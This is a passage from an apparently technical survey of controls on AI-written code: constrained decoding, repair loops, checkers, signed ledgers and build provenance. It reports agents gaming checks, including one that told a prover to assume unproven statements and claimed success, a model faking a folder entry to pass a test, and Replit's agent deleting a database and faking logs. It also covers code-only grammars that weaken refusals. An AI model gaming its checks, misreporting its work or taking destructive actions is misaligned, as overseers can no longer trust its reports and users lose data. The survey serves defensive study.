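This doesn't contradict Park and colleagues, because the two groups compare the mask with different alternatives. Suppose that in the earlier example only programs starting with B do what the manager asked. Then 10% of the programs are correct with or without the mask, so the mask is no worse than having no constraint. But if the company instead discards invalid programs and tries again, 92% of the programs it keeps are correct, so the mask is much worse than the best way of meeting the same constraint.

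Different scoring may also explain why Lee and colleagues found a small drop in performance and Nguyen and colleagues found none. Lee and colleagues tried to recover correct answers from outputs that broke the format, while Nguyen and colleagues counted those outputs as wrong. The stricter scoring suits security rules better, because a program that makes a forbidden call has failed even if its results are correct.

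Both groups found that it helps to let the model work out its answer in ordinary prose before applying the format. On a puzzle about joining the last letters of several names, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 77% when it reasoned inside masked JSON, and its score varied widely between runs and prompts. When it reasoned freely and a second model extracted the answer under a mask, the average was 90% and hardly varied. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) gets a similar benefit from a single model, which reasons freely and then switches to the constrained format, using 5 to 20 extra tokens. A code-writing model could also plan in prose, with the mask applied only to the program.

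### Speed and unfinished programs

*Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports that masked generation is nearly as fast as unconstrained generation, even for full programming languages such as Java, Go and Python. The engine must also prepare each grammar before first use, and it may have to repeat this step if an agent's permitted language changes as it works. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* reports preparing grammars 17.7 times faster than SynCode, an earlier tool. Another tool in that comparison couldn't prepare the Java grammar at all, and it crashed or ran forever on Python and Go.

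There is less evidence about how often masked models fail to finish a program. Özgü and colleagues suspect that a mask can make a model write longer outputs, because the model may start an output that has only long valid endings. This would explain why their correction ran faster than the plain mask on logic formulas, although it does more computation at each step. In a fail-closed system, unfinished programs would mean lost work for the company.

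### Restricting format and restricting effects

Nguyen and colleagues assume in their proof that the correct answer satisfies the rule. This is nearly always true when the rule restricts format, because a model can put any answer into a JSON field, but it is true only for some tasks when the rule restricts what the code does.

The sales totals need no network connection, so a mask that excludes networking functions removes only wrong programs. In this case the mask resembles what Nguyen and colleagues call a validity constraint, which excludes answers that can't be right, such as text where the answer must be a whole number. Validity constraints gave Nguyen and colleagues their most consistent gains, of up to 17.4%. But if the manager wants the program to email the report, the same mask excludes every correct program, and no decoding method can recover one. This explains part of the losses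 in Elba's Slack tests.

How much an effect restriction limits a model's usefulness to a company depends mainly on how many of the company's tasks need the forbidden effect. Tests with JSON, maths and word puzzles can't measure that. The company could estimate it by having the model answer past requests in the restricted language.

Methods that only steer a model can have drawbacks too. Livshits describes prefix tuning, which influences a model through trained values placed before the prompt. It raised the share of CodeGen-2.7B's programs that were secure from 59% to 92%, but he notes that it may also make the code less likely to work.

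When the permitted language can't express what the user wants, a masked model still has to write something. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls the result "wrong answer, valid schema" and describes it as a particular danger for models under 3 billion parameters, which may need much of their capacity just to follow the format. Asked to email the report, a model limited to the reporting language might print the totals and stop. If the surrounding software then reports success, the manager will think the email was sent.

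### When the model can't decline

A model that writes freely can say that a task is impossible or refuse a harmful request. A mask that allows only code blocks both replies, because prose is not a valid program. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (Zhang, Lu and Li, June 2026) reported that code-only constraints can weaken a model's safety training.

The danger is greatest when the grammar covers a general-purpose language and restricts only its syntax, because the model can no longer refuse but can still write every dangerous operation. A model limited to the reporting language can't do much harm even if it can't refuse.

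A designer can keep a way to decline inside the grammar. The reporting language needs only three rules:

```
program ::= statement+ | statement* refusal
refusal ::= "decline(" REASON ")\n"
REASON  ::= "harmful" | "impossible" | "unclear"
```

These rules let the model decline after it has written a few lines, which matters because it can't delete them. The surrounding software has to wait until the whole program is written and run none of it if it contains `decline`. The fixed list of reasons leaves almost no room for hidden data.

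Adding rules that allow a refusal doesn't ensure that the model will use them. Suppose a model has learned to refuse in prose, and at the start of its reply gives prose a probability of 0.96, `total` 0.03 and `decline` 0.01. Once the mask removes prose, the model declines only 0.01 / 0.04 = 25% of the time. The prompt should explain the refusal form, and the developer should train the model to use it.

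Letting the model write prose before the program improves accuracy and solves part of this problem. If the model declines the request in prose, the software can stop before it applies the code grammar. But the software shouldn't treat reassuring prose as evidence that the code is safe. Wadhwa and colleagues examined cases in which a model's written reasoning contained a draft that passed the scanner. The final code still had more than a 10% chance of failing in 22% of these cases for one model and 49% for another.

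The operator, the company that runs the service, also has to control the choice of grammar, because a user who supplies their own can leave out the refusal form. An operator that accepts custom grammars could add a refusal form to each one and screen each request before generation starts. Neither measure works for an open model that people run on their own machines, because they control the engine.

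For those models, the protection has to come from training. Zhang, Lu and Li trained models to refuse in prose when they can, and to write harmless code unrelated to the request when only code is possible. They used many different harmless programs as examples so that the safe behaviour wouldn't depend on one fixed pattern. They report that this restored safety under code-only constraints and slightly reduced performance on ordinary programming tasks. But an unrelated program is a poor reply to an agent, because it may pass every check and run as if it were the answer. An operator who controls the grammar would do better to include an explicit `decline`, which the software can detect and report to the user.

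## Repairing rejected code

A model can end a job itself by using `decline`, but when a checker rejects a program, the surrounding software has to determine what happens next. This affects how many tasks get finished and how far the company can rely on the checker.

### Four responses to a rejection

The simplest response is to stop. The software discards the program and reports to the manager that it has nothing safe to run. No unsafe program can result from the rejection, but each false alarm leaves a task undone.

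The software can also send the same request again and check the new program. This works when the mistake was random, but hardly helps when the model makes the same mistake every time. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) gives the example of a function that stores a user's text in the header of a web response. Qwen3-Coder-30B wrote five versions, and none checked the text for line breaks, which an attacker could use to insert extra headers. The task comes from CWEval, a benchmark of 119 tasks that tests whether each program works and whether it is secure. The model passed both kinds of test in 54.6% of single attempts, and at least one of five attempts passed on 64.7% of tasks. Even with a perfect checker, four extra attempts could therefore have raised the pass rate by only about ten percentage points.

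A third response is to rewrite the program mechanically, for instance by deleting every line that the checker rejects. (STELP does something related when it rebuilds a program from permitted operations.) In the leaking sales program, deleting the import and the upload leaves the safe version. But if a program calls a function that removes customers' names, and that function isn't on the allowlist, deleting the call produces a program that passes the check and prints the names. Replacing a rejected line with one that halts the program is safer, though it doesn't undo anything the program has already done.

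Finally, the software can return the program to the model with a diagnosis and check the new version, which makes a repair loop.

### The sales program in a repair loop

A fail-closed repair loop needs only a few lines:

```python
def produce(request, limit=3):
    program, report = None, None
    for attempt in range(limit):
        program = generate(request, program, report)
        passed, report = run_every_check(program)
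        if passed:
            return program
    return None
```

`run_every_check` counts a crash or time-out as a failure, and nothing runs the program until `produce` returns it. Suppose the model starts with the version that uploads the customer rows:

| Attempt | Program | Verdict | Report to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Imports `urllib.request` and uploads the rows | Rejected | The import is not permitted |
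| 2 | Drops the import but keeps the upload call | Rejected | The call is not permitted |
| 3 | Only totals and prints | Accepted | None |

If the third program had failed too, the loop would have returned nothing, and the manager would have received a message instead of a report. Releasing that program just because it had fewer faults than the first would have been a mistake.

The loop repeats every check on the whole program because a repair can introduce a new problem. On the second attempt, the model might have replaced the upload with a line that writes the rows to a public folder. A loop that rechecked only the import would have accepted the new line.

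### SemaPLC

*SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop of this kind for the small computers that control factory equipment. Its agent compares each program with the written requirement, compiles it inside an existing project and runs it with simulated inputs. Each check can prompt at most two repairs, and editing the program doesn't reset the count. Any edit voids all earlier check results, so the system doesn't rely on the agent to predict what the edit might affect.

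SemaPLC compares each of the agent's claims of success with a log of the tools the agent ran, and treats a claim without a matching record as unchecked. Before delivery, it confirms that the file is identical to the version that compiled. If the program still fails after the last allowed repair, SemaPLC reports the task as incomplete.

In one task, a valve setting had to be 500 when flow was low and 2,500 when a sensor failed. The agent's program compiled, but it chose 2,500 in a simulation of low flow. The agent corrected the line that chose the setting, then compiled the program and ran the simulation again.

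Tu and colleagues tested SemaPLC on 65 tasks set in existing projects, scoring how closely each program's outputs matched those of a reference program. It averaged 52.2 out of 100 across seven models, compared with 31.4 for the best of three other systems. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, adding all three kinds of check raised the score from 23.1 to 54.1 and the tokens used per task from 34,000 to 129,000. Much of the gain in score came from programs that had previously failed to build or run.

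Feedback helped these agents finish more work. But the agent also wrote the simulated scenarios and their expected results, so if it misread the requirement, the program and the test could contain the same error.

### How the risk grows with each attempt

Critics of repair loops object that every retry gives an unsafe program another chance to slip through. If a checker wrongly accepts a share f of unsafe programs, and a model submits n unsafe programs, the chance that the checker accepts one of them is:

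1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

This formula assumes the checker's errors are independent. With f = 2%, the chance is 1 − 0.98² ≈ 4% after two attempts and 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18% after ten.

A model's attempts may all be unsafe because the model is hostile, because it is following a planted instruction, or because it keeps making the same mistake, as Qwen3-Coder-30B did with the header function. A model that sometimes gets the task right carries much less risk, because the checker usually accepts a safe program, which ends the loop, before it lets an unsafe one through. Suppose half of a model's attempts are safe and the checker accepts all of those. The chance of releasing an unsafe program is then 1% with one attempt and stays below 2% however many attempts the company allows. An attempt limit therefore matters most when a model never writes a safe program.

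The errors may not be independent, either. A deterministic checker always gives the same verdict on the same program, so resubmitting it unchanged doesn't help. But a model given the reason for a rejection can change the detail that caused it, and f may then rise with each attempt.

A sound check avoids this problem because it never accepts a program that breaks its rule. With f = 0, the formula gives zero for any number of attempts, so retries add no risk. This holds only for the rule the check enforces. If someone mistakenly allowlists a function that can send data, each retry gives the model another chance to use it.

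### Programs that only look correct

One experiment suggested that models can get better at passing a weak check without getting better at the task. In *LLM-Enhanced Symbolic Control for Safety-Critical Applications*, Bayat, Abate and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o turn descriptions of a room into code for route-planning software. A second copy of GPT-4o compared the code with the description and reported any mistakes. The researchers limited the loop to two rounds because in longer loops the first model sometimes got past the checker with wrong code that looked valid. They don't report how often this happened, and code that only looks valid is much more likely to get past a language model than past an allowlist. The two-round loop still produced correct code for 39 of 60 descriptions, compared with 34 when no model checked it.

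*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem more carefully. It ran GPT-5.4-mini through five rounds of repair on the CWEval tasks with four kinds of feedback, including that of its own system, FALCON. The benchmark's tests stayed hidden throughout. The table gives the change from the first round to the fifth, in percentage points.

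| Source of feedback | Programs it approved | Programs that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | +33.3 | +25.2 |
| CodeQL, a code scanner | +5.0 | +6.7 |
| A model that reads the code | +16.0 | 0.0 |
| A model that writes tests with expected results | +11.8 | −1.7 |

More approvals did not mean better programs, but a company that watched only the third source would have concluded that its loop was working. The hidden tests also check whether programs work, so some of the gap may come from broken features rather than surviving flaws.

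FALCON bases its feedback on what the code does when it runs. One model writes short scripts that call the new code with hostile inputs but don't state the expected result. The scripts run in a sandbox that records what happens. FALCON discards any script that produces false evidence, for example by performing the forbidden operation itself. It then checks the remaining records for crashes, applies 21 fixed rules, and uses a model to judge cases that are still unclear. If it finds a violation, it gives the coding model a counterexample containing the script, the record and the reason for the verdict.

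Le and colleagues also measured how often different checkers missed a violation. The last two columns below show the results of the earlier formula for a model that makes only unsafe attempts.

| Checker | Violations missed | Chance of acceptance in two attempts | In five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 66.4% | 89% | 99.6% |
| GPT-5.2, reading the code | 28.1% | 48% | 81% |
| FALCON, crashes and fixed rules only | 2.6% | 5% | 12% |
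| FALCON, with GPT-5.2 for unclear cases | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1% |

These figures overstate how well FALCON performs in normal use, because the researchers supplied inputs with known results. Normally, a model has to find inputs that expose a flaw. FALCON flagged 20% of the tasks when the researchers asked GPT-5.4 for one script per task, and 40% when they asked for 10 to 20.

FALCON also helped less on larger projects. On 186 tasks that required changes to existing Python projects, it raised the share of GPT-5.4's solutions that passed the security tests from 20.3% to 25.3%, so good feedback alone evidently doesn't make the code from a five-round loop safe.

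Training a model against a checker resembles a very long repair loop, and Le and colleagues found the same pattern in training. A small model trained to satisfy either a static analyser or a learned security score kept earning higher rewards even as its results on hidden tests eventually fell.

The risk also affects systems that use a model to decide which code needs repair. *Reflection-Driven Control for Trustworthy Code Agents* (Wang, Quan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design in which a model labels code "SAFE" or "UNSAFE". Code labeled "SAFE" skips repair and goes into a library of safe cases, so a flaw that the model misses could end up in the library.

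### Tests written before the program

Al Mamun and Uddin try to prevent a model from changing the tests to fit its code. Their system, SecGent, finds entries in MITRE's catalogue of weaknesses that seem relevant to the task. A model then writes one functional test and one security test before any code exists, and SecGent freezes both. The coding model never receives the tests, only messages about failures. It gets at most two repairs, and SecGent keeps a repair only if it passes a test that the previous version failed and still passes every test that the previous version passed.

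With Claude Sonnet 5.5, these repairs raised the share of programs that were both working and secure from 89.4% to 92.1%. Across five models, SecGent started repairs on 1,292 programs and kept a repaired version of 291. In CWEval's independent tests, 71 of these became both working and secure, while another 11 went from meeting both standards to failing at least one. Of the 71, all but five had not worked before the repair, so the loop mostly fixed broken features rather than security flaws.

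One of the 11 failures shows how a frozen test can still mislead a model. The task was to list the contents of a folder. Gemma 4's first program did so correctly, but the test wrongly required the folder's own name to appear in the list. Gemma 4 had no hostile aim and had never read the test, but it responded to the failure message by adding a fake entry with that name. SecGent kept the new version.

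A false rejection can therefore do more damage in a repair loop than at a simple checkpoint. The checkpoint would only have blocked the correct program, but the loop replaced it with a wrong one. Le and colleagues' filter for faked evidence helps with this problem. It discarded 11.4% of 24,515 attack scripts, and some of the discarded scripts might otherwise have sent good code back for repair.

### A prover as judge

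A proof checker is much less likely to accept code that only looks correct. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes coding agents that wrote security software in SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for proof. The tool GNATprove lists the statements that must be true for the program to avoid run-time errors and meet its specification, then tries to prove each one. The agent uses any failures to revise the code. GNATprove proved all 49,280 statements for about 78,000 lines of code, including encryption routines and a messaging client. Philipp estimates that this took 20 to 40 times less supervision than verification by hand, but the estimate is based on only one comparison.

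Even so, the agent found ways around the prover. When it couldn't prove some statements in an early version, it told GNATprove to assume they were true and reported success. After a human reviewer noticed this, Philipp added an instruction forbidding it, but the agent then marked many sections of code as exempt from proof. He couldn't ban exemptions altogether because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, needs them.

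In both cases, the agent had changed what GNATprove was supposed to prove, and GNATprove didn't wrongly accept a proof. A sound check protects a repair loop only if the model can't change the rule being checked. In the sales example, the allowlist therefore has to be stored where the model can't edit it, and nothing written in the program may switch off a check.

Some faults passed every proof because nobody had specified the property they broke. In a program for secure remote connections, the agent put two values in the wrong order when deriving encryption keys. The fault appeared only when the program exchanged an encrypted message with OpenSSH, an independent program that follows the same standard.

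### Which of these loops exclude effects

FALCON and SecGent test for vulnerabilities, SemaPLC tests how a controller behaves, and the SPARK loop proves that code avoids run-time errors and that some parts of it compute the right result. None of the four is designed to exclude effects such as network connections.

| System | Limit on repair | If repair fails |
|---|---|---|
| SemaPLC | Two repairs per check | Reports the task as incomplete |
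| FALCON | Five rounds | Keeps the last version it checked if the model's next repair call fails |
| SecGent | Two repairs | Keeps the best version so far |
| SPARK loop | A supervisor decides | The supervisor gives new directions |

SecGent also keeps the first program if its tests are unusable. That is reasonable for a benchmark that scores every program afterwards, but a security gate that did this would fail open.

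A program that is secure by these standards may still break a rule about effects. One of SecGent's secure solutions starts a separate program to list a folder. It prevents an attacker from inserting commands, but a company that forbids starting other programs would have to reject it. FALCON's rules are closer to the sales example because they cover secrets in a program's output and requests to addresses an attacker chose. FALCON might catch the upload of customer rows, but only if one of its scripts triggered that part of the program. A company that wants to exclude the upload should put an allowlist check inside the loop and use these other tests to find ordinary flaws.

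### How much a diagnosis should reveal

To repair code that breaks a rule by mistake, a model needs a report that identifies the rule and where the code broke it. If the report contains only "rejected", a repair is little better than a fresh attempt. Le and colleagues' results suggest that concrete evidence helps a great deal, but FALCON's verdicts were also more accurate than the others, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the added detail.

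The detail in an error report that helps a model repair its code can also help a hostile model find gaps in the checker. A plain accept or reject reveals at most one bit about the checker, while a long report can reveal far more.

Whether this matters depends on the check. A company can publish the full rules of a sound check, because a model that knows them still can't get a forbidden program accepted. Saltzer and Schroeder made a similar argument when they wrote that a protection mechanism shouldn't depend on attackers' ignorance of its design. Secrecy has more value for a scanner or a model judge, which both miss some unsafe programs. Consider two reports on the leaking sales program:

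- "Line 2 imports `urllib.request`. The only permitted import is `csv`."
- "Line 9 matches a blocked pattern for web requests."

The first report directs the model towards the permitted language. The second may lead even an honest model to make the request in another way, and the scanner may have no pattern for it.

Hiding the check doesn't fully solve the problem, since Gemma 4 fitted its program to a test it had never read. A company could instead give the model full reports from its sound checks and run the less reliable ones only once, at the end. A rejection then would end the job without explanation to the model, and a person could look into possible false alarms. Some good programs would be lost, and none of these studies tested this as a way of deciding what to release. But Le and colleagues applied the same principle when they kept CWEval's tests out of the loop, which is why they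 could use those tests to find out how little the judge's approvals meant.

Reports can also expose data. If a check runs the program on real customer rows and an error message quotes one, sending that message to the model also sends the row to the model's provider. FALCON avoids this by planting artificial secrets in its sandbox.

The attempt limit also has to cover the whole task. Otherwise, an agent that has used all three attempts could resubmit the sales request in slightly different words and get three more, while keeping what it learned from the earlier reports.

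## What a signed ledger of accepted code proves

After a repair loop produces a safe sales program, the manager may want to run it every Monday. The scheduler, which is separate software, may open a file that someone has edited or replaced since the check, or one that was never checked. A signed ledger is an append-only list with an entry for each accepted program. The scheduler can use it to find out whether the checkpoint accepted that exact file.

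### What an entry contains

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. With a good one, such as SHA-256, nobody knows how to find two inputs that give the same value. Adding a single space to the sales program produces an unrelated hash, so the hash identifies the exact bytes that the checkpoint examined. An entry might look like this:

| Field | Value |
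|---|---|
| Program | SHA-256 hash of the file |
| Policy | Allowlist, version 7 |
| Checker | Version 1.4 |
| Model | Name and version of the model that wrote the program |
| Verdict | Accepted |
| Time | 5 October 2026, 09:14 |

The checkpoint links the entries by hashing each record together with the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ)

It then signs hᵢ with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. *Soei* (2026), an unreviewed preprint about logging the work of coding agents, uses the same kind of chain. Its software puts each record into a standard form before hashing it, so the same content always gives the same hash. The prototype verified about 126,000 entries a second. At that rate, a million entries would take about eight seconds.

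Some designs replace the signature with an HMAC, a code computed from the data and a secret key. Verifying an HMAC requires the same key as creating one, so anyone who can verify it can also forge it, and it can't convince an outsider who doesn't trust the company. The agent must not be able to read the key. In *Assay* (2026), another preprint, the process that carries out the agent's tool calls can hold the key. By default, Madatha's system stamps its list of installed agent definitions with a key derived from a file path, and he acknowledges that a hostile process running under the same user account could forge the stamp.

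### A chain of three records

Suppose the ledger has three entries, and h₀ is a fixed starting value:

| Record | Program | Hash that the checkpoint signs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sales totals | h₁ = H(h₀, record 1) |
| 2 | Customer mailing | h₂ = H(h₁, record 2) |
| 3 | Stock report | h₃ = H(h₂, record 3) |

An attacker without the signing key changes record 2 to contain the hash of a leaking program. Anyone who recomputes the chain gets a different h₂, which doesn't match the signature on record 2. Since h₃ depends on h₂, it changes too, and the signature on record 3 also fails.

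An attacker with the signing key can change record 2, recompute both hashes and sign them again. The new chain passes every check. Deleting records from the end of the chain doesn't even require the key. If someone deletes record 3, the first two records still form a valid chain with valid signatures. If record 3 had withdrawn an earlier acceptance, deleting it would make the withdrawn program look acceptable again.

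The company that operates the ledger may have reason to rewrite it after an incident. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that keeping an append-only log inside the operator's own systems doesn't by itself remove the need to trust the operator.

### Published heads and independent witnesses

The latest hash in a chain, called the head, depends on every entry before it. If the company publishes the head, h₃, somewhere it can't alter, anyone who keeps a copy of h₃ can detect both kinds of tampering, because a rebuilt chain ends in a different value and a shortened chain ends before h₃.

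With a simple chain, an auditor who holds an old head has to hash every later record to confirm that a new head extends it. A Merkle tree makes this much faster by hashing records in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single value called the root remains. If ℓᵢ is the hash of record i, the roots for three and four records are:

R₃ = H(H(ℓ₁, ℓ₂), ℓ₃)

R₄ = H(H(ℓ₁, ℓ₂), H(ℓ₃, ℓ₄))

To show that R₄ extends R₃, the operator supplies a consistency proof consisting of a = H(ℓ₁, ℓ₂), ℓ₃ and ℓ₄. The auditor confirms that H(a, ℓ₃) = R₃ and that H(a, H(ℓ₃, ℓ₄)) = R₄. If the operator had altered record 2, a would have changed, and the new value could not produce the old root. For a million records, the proof needs only about 20 hashes. A similar proof shows that a particular record is in the tree.

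Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, uses Merkle trees at internet scale. *NovaFabric* (2026), a preprint on evidence about agents, reports that Certificate Transparency's designers recognized that a dishonest operator can keep two trees, each consistent with its own past, and show one to auditors and the other to everyone else. Users could detect this by comparing the tree heads they receive, but the designers left the method for later work. Syta and colleagues proposed having independent witnesses sign each head before anyone accepts it. If each witness signs a new head only after checking that it extends the last one, and the scheduler requires signatures from more than half of the witnesses, the operator can't maintain two histories unless at least one witness cheats.

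Witnesses can't tell whether a record was false when the checkpoint wrote it. *EVM-Anchored Provenance for AI-Assisted Code Evolution* (2026), which proposes recording development steps on a blockchain, acknowledges that its design has this limitation.

### Running only what the ledger lists

A ledger prevents nothing unless software consults it before a program runs. A scheduler that uses the ledger as a gate would take four steps:

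1. Read the file into memory once and compute its hash.
2. Find an acceptance for that hash, then verify its signature and its place under a recent head that the witnesses have signed.
3. Confirm that the acceptance covers this task and this data, that its policy and checker versions are still current, and that no later entry revokes it.
4. Run the bytes in memory without opening the file again.

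The scheduler runs nothing if a step fails or the ledger is unreachable, as Dobrin and Chmiel require of any outside control. Any change to the program, even a new comment, requires a new acceptance, just as any edit voids earlier test results in SemaPLC.

The third step prevents someone from using the sales program's acceptance to run the same code on payroll records. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) describes a similar protection for signed human decisions. In this unreviewed design, every decision has a unique identifier and an age limit, so nobody can reuse an old approval.

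The company could let the scheduler cache acceptances for an hour so that scheduled work continues when the ledger is down, but then a revoked program could keep running for up to an hour.

Companies can also place a gate earlier, where new code joins a project. Kainan and Hershman (2026) warn in *Agentic process evidence* that this gate can fail open, because GitHub treats a required check as passed if it reports "skipped". A check that finds no evidence therefore has to report a failure.

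### Revocation and code that arrives later

Suppose the company discovers that version 1.4 of its checker let programs write to any file. Each ledger entry records the checker version, so the company can find every program that version 1.4 accepted, add a revocation for each, and recheck them all with a corrected version. The old entries stay as a record of the mistake. *Assay* also handles changes by adding a new entry that identifies the one it replaces.

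Revoking a signing key calls for a different rule. In Fernandez's design, signatures a person made before the revocation stay valid, and later ones fail. This works when an employee leaves. But a thief who steals the key can backdate a record, so the record's position under the witnessed heads is better evidence of its age than the date written on it. The rule would be wrong for a faulty checker, because its earlier acceptances are as doubtful as its later ones.

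A ledger entry that hashes only the program's own text does not cover the libraries the program loads. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious package files under the name of TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*, the attackers' code could run automatically during installation. If a checkpoint had accepted a program that used TanStack the day before, and the program's installer fetched the newest version of each library, the program would still have matched its ledger entry while it installed the attackers' code.

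The ledger entry therefore needs the hash of every library, and the installer has to reject any library that doesn't match. Madatha's system already checks agent definitions this way, and stops if a download's hash doesn't match. Fixed hashes keep out later malicious versions, but they don't help if the company has approved a malicious version.

### From checked source to running binary

The Python interpreter runs the sales program from the same text that the checker examined. In a compiled language, the checker reads source text, but the machine runs a binary that a compiler and linker produced from it. Accepting the source covers the binary only if another trustworthy record shows that the binary was built from that source.

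*Build-Authorized Evidence for Opaque Calls* (Yi, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, examines how much such a record has to cover. A compiler can speed up a program by removing a repeated memory read after a call to a library, but only if the library doesn't change the value. The compiler can't look inside a library it has only in binary form, so a trusted person supplies a written claim about what the library does. Yi's software issues a receipt that ties the claim to the exact library file, the calling code, the compiler's tools and the build commands. If everything matches, the compiler removes the read; otherwise it leaves the code alone or the build stops.

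The software also copies the checked files to a private folder and builds from those copies, so nobody can swap a library between the check and its use. In tests with three real library functions, it reduced the reads from two to one without changing the results, and it never allowed this change when the inputs had been altered. It refused a function from the image library libjpeg because that function calls code supplied by its user, which may change the value being read. Identifying the library therefore wasn't enough to determine what the call would do. For the same reason, a ledger entry for a program that accepts plug-ins gives little assurance about the plug-ins.

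For three small test programs, Yi's software also examined the finished binary and confirmed that the protected call reached the library code named in the receipt. This check narrows the gap between source and binary for one call in each program, but it still relies on the compiler and linker. In a separate timing test, the median build time rose from 118 to 515 milliseconds. Yi stresses that a receipt establishes which library a claim refers to, but that someone still has to make sure the claim is true.

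*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026), another preprint, proposes that a machine use secure hardware or cryptography to prove it ran code whose hash is registered and audited. The proof would detect a substituted binary but not a mistake in the audit.

### The case for demanding evidence

*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026), an unreviewed position paper, makes the broadest argument for records of this kind. It argues that the software around an agent should block dangerous actions and refuse to mark a task complete without evidence. The paper calls evidence "hard" if a deterministic program can verify it without trusting the agent, for example by rerunning the tests. An agent's statement that the tests passed is "soft" evidence.

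They collected 52 publicly reported incidents from March 2016 to January 2026 and judged whether working controls outside the model could have prevented each one. They classified 40 as fully preventable, 11 as partly preventable, and one as mainly a problem with the model's own goals. They also examined 32 cases, one of them disputed, in which an AI system falsely reported success. For the undisputed cases, they required a dated public incident, a known truth that contradicted the system's claim, and two independent sources. They then identified the smallest piece of evidence that would have exposed each false claim:

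| Evidence needed | Cases |
|---|---|
| Looking up a citation | 8 |
| A captured log | 8 |
| A test run | 7 |
| Human approval | 5 |
| The state of an outside system | 3 |
| A screenshot | 1 |

The figures aren't estimates of how many incidents these controls would prevent in practice, because Ng and colleagues studied only known failures, judged them with hindsight and assumed the controls worked. They treat the survey as evidence of a recurring pattern, not as proof of what caused each incident. The 40 preventable incidents mostly support sandboxes, permissions and filters, since those are the controls the survey covered.

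The 32 false reports are a reason to check an agent's claims, but most of the checks would work without a hash chain. Rerunning the tests, for example, exposes a broken program whether or not the log entries are linked. A tamper-evident log matters when somebody may falsify the evidence. In one of the incidents, Replit's coding agent deleted a database, then created 4,000 fake users and false logs that hid the deletion. A log that the agent couldn't alter could have exposed the deception, but preventing the deletion would have required a control on the agent's actions.

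Ng and colleagues also claim that an agent can't produce a valid test run for a change that leaks data. The leaking sales program is a counterexample. It prints the correct totals, so it would pass any test that checked only those.

### What in-toto, SLSA and Sigstore establish

Software companies already sign records of how they build and distribute programs. Three widely known systems do related jobs:

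| System | What it records | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| in-toto | That a named step produced a named file | Whether the step was safe |
| SLSA | The build service, source, settings and dependencies behind a file | Whether the source was safe |
| Sigstore | Which identity signed a file | Whether the file is safe, and who distributed it |

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) also sets levels for how well a build service protects its records. SLSA stores these records in in-toto's format, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) explains that publishers who use Sigstore don't have to guard a long-lived key. They log in with an existing identity, receive a short-lived certificate, and sign the file. Sigstore then adds the signature to a public log called Rekor. *From Agent Output to Authorized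 Transition* (2026) warns against treating any of these records as automatic proof that software is safe or meets its requirements.

In the TanStack attack, the attackers planted code in a cache that the project's release process later loaded. That code took a login credential from the build machine's memory and used it to publish packages with valid signatures. The signed records correctly named the repository, workflow and build service, so a rule that required the expected builder would have accepted the packages.

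StepSecurity, a security vendor, said that the packages had valid records at SLSA's Build Level 3. The SLSA project says that the build service had reached only Level 2, which doesn't require the service to isolate builds from one another, and that Level 3 would have blocked the poisoned cache (SLSA, 2026). The project has an interest in defending its framework, but it also concedes that when attackers control code inside a trusted build, no rule applied to the resulting record can repair the damage.

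The project suggests two measures that don't depend on the original record. The first is an alert for packages published by failed runs, which could have caught the attack within minutes because both runs that published malicious packages failed. The second is for independent organisations to build the same source on their own machines. If the build is reproducible, meaning the same source always gives identical bytes, a difference between the two results reveals tampering. Rebuilding would also help to connect a company's checked source to its binary.

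Records of AI-written code are much less established. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, with engineers approving it. Yet Kainan and Hershman report that no widely adopted standard links an agent's session to the code it produced. They propose recording that link in an in-toto statement and using a gate to block code that lacks such a statement. Both work for JFrog, which sells software for storing and distributing code. They don't report running the system. In the proposed format, a valid statement must name an owner but can omit the model that wrote the code.

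Ng and colleagues found that 11 of 12 agent systems captured tool output, but only two, GitHub Copilot's coding agent and the research benchmark OSWorld, had a documented gate that required evidence before accepting work. So most of these systems already collect some of the evidence a ledger would need, but they leave users to check it.

### What the ledger adds to the check

A valid entry shows that whoever controlled the key accepted specific bytes under a specific rule, but the rule may still be wrong. Fernandez makes the same point about human approvals, where a malicious decision by a genuine key holder passes verification, although the signature makes the decision hard to deny. Requiring signatures from two people protects against one stolen key, but not against a faulty checker that both people trust.

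When a check is sound and fast, the scheduler hardly needs a ledger for safety, because it can repeat the syntax-tree check on the bytes in memory just before running them instead of relying on an old signature. A ledger is more useful for checks that are too slow to repeat, such as a human review. It also lets an outside auditor find out which rule and which checker version the company applied in June. To repeat the check, the auditor needs the program itself, which the company has to keep because nobody can recover a program from its hash. The auditor can't reliably repeat a model judge's verdict if the provider has since changed or withdrawn the model.

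When a check is unsound, the ledger doesn't reduce the share of unsafe programs that pass. It can even make a mistake last longer, because the scheduler will run a wrongly accepted program every Monday based on a single verdict. The ledger helps after someone discovers the fault, because the company can then identify and stop every program that the faulty version of the check accepted.

A ledger could give earlier warning if the checkpoint also recorded rejections. If a checker wrongly accepts 2% of unsafe programs, a model that writes only unsafe programs has a 55% chance of getting one accepted within 40 attempts, by the earlier formula for repeated attempts. An acceptance after 39 rejections deserves far more suspicion than one on the first attempt, but the two look identical in a ledger that lists only accepted programs. Recording every attempt under the original task would also expose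 an agent that rewords the sales request to get around its attempt limit.
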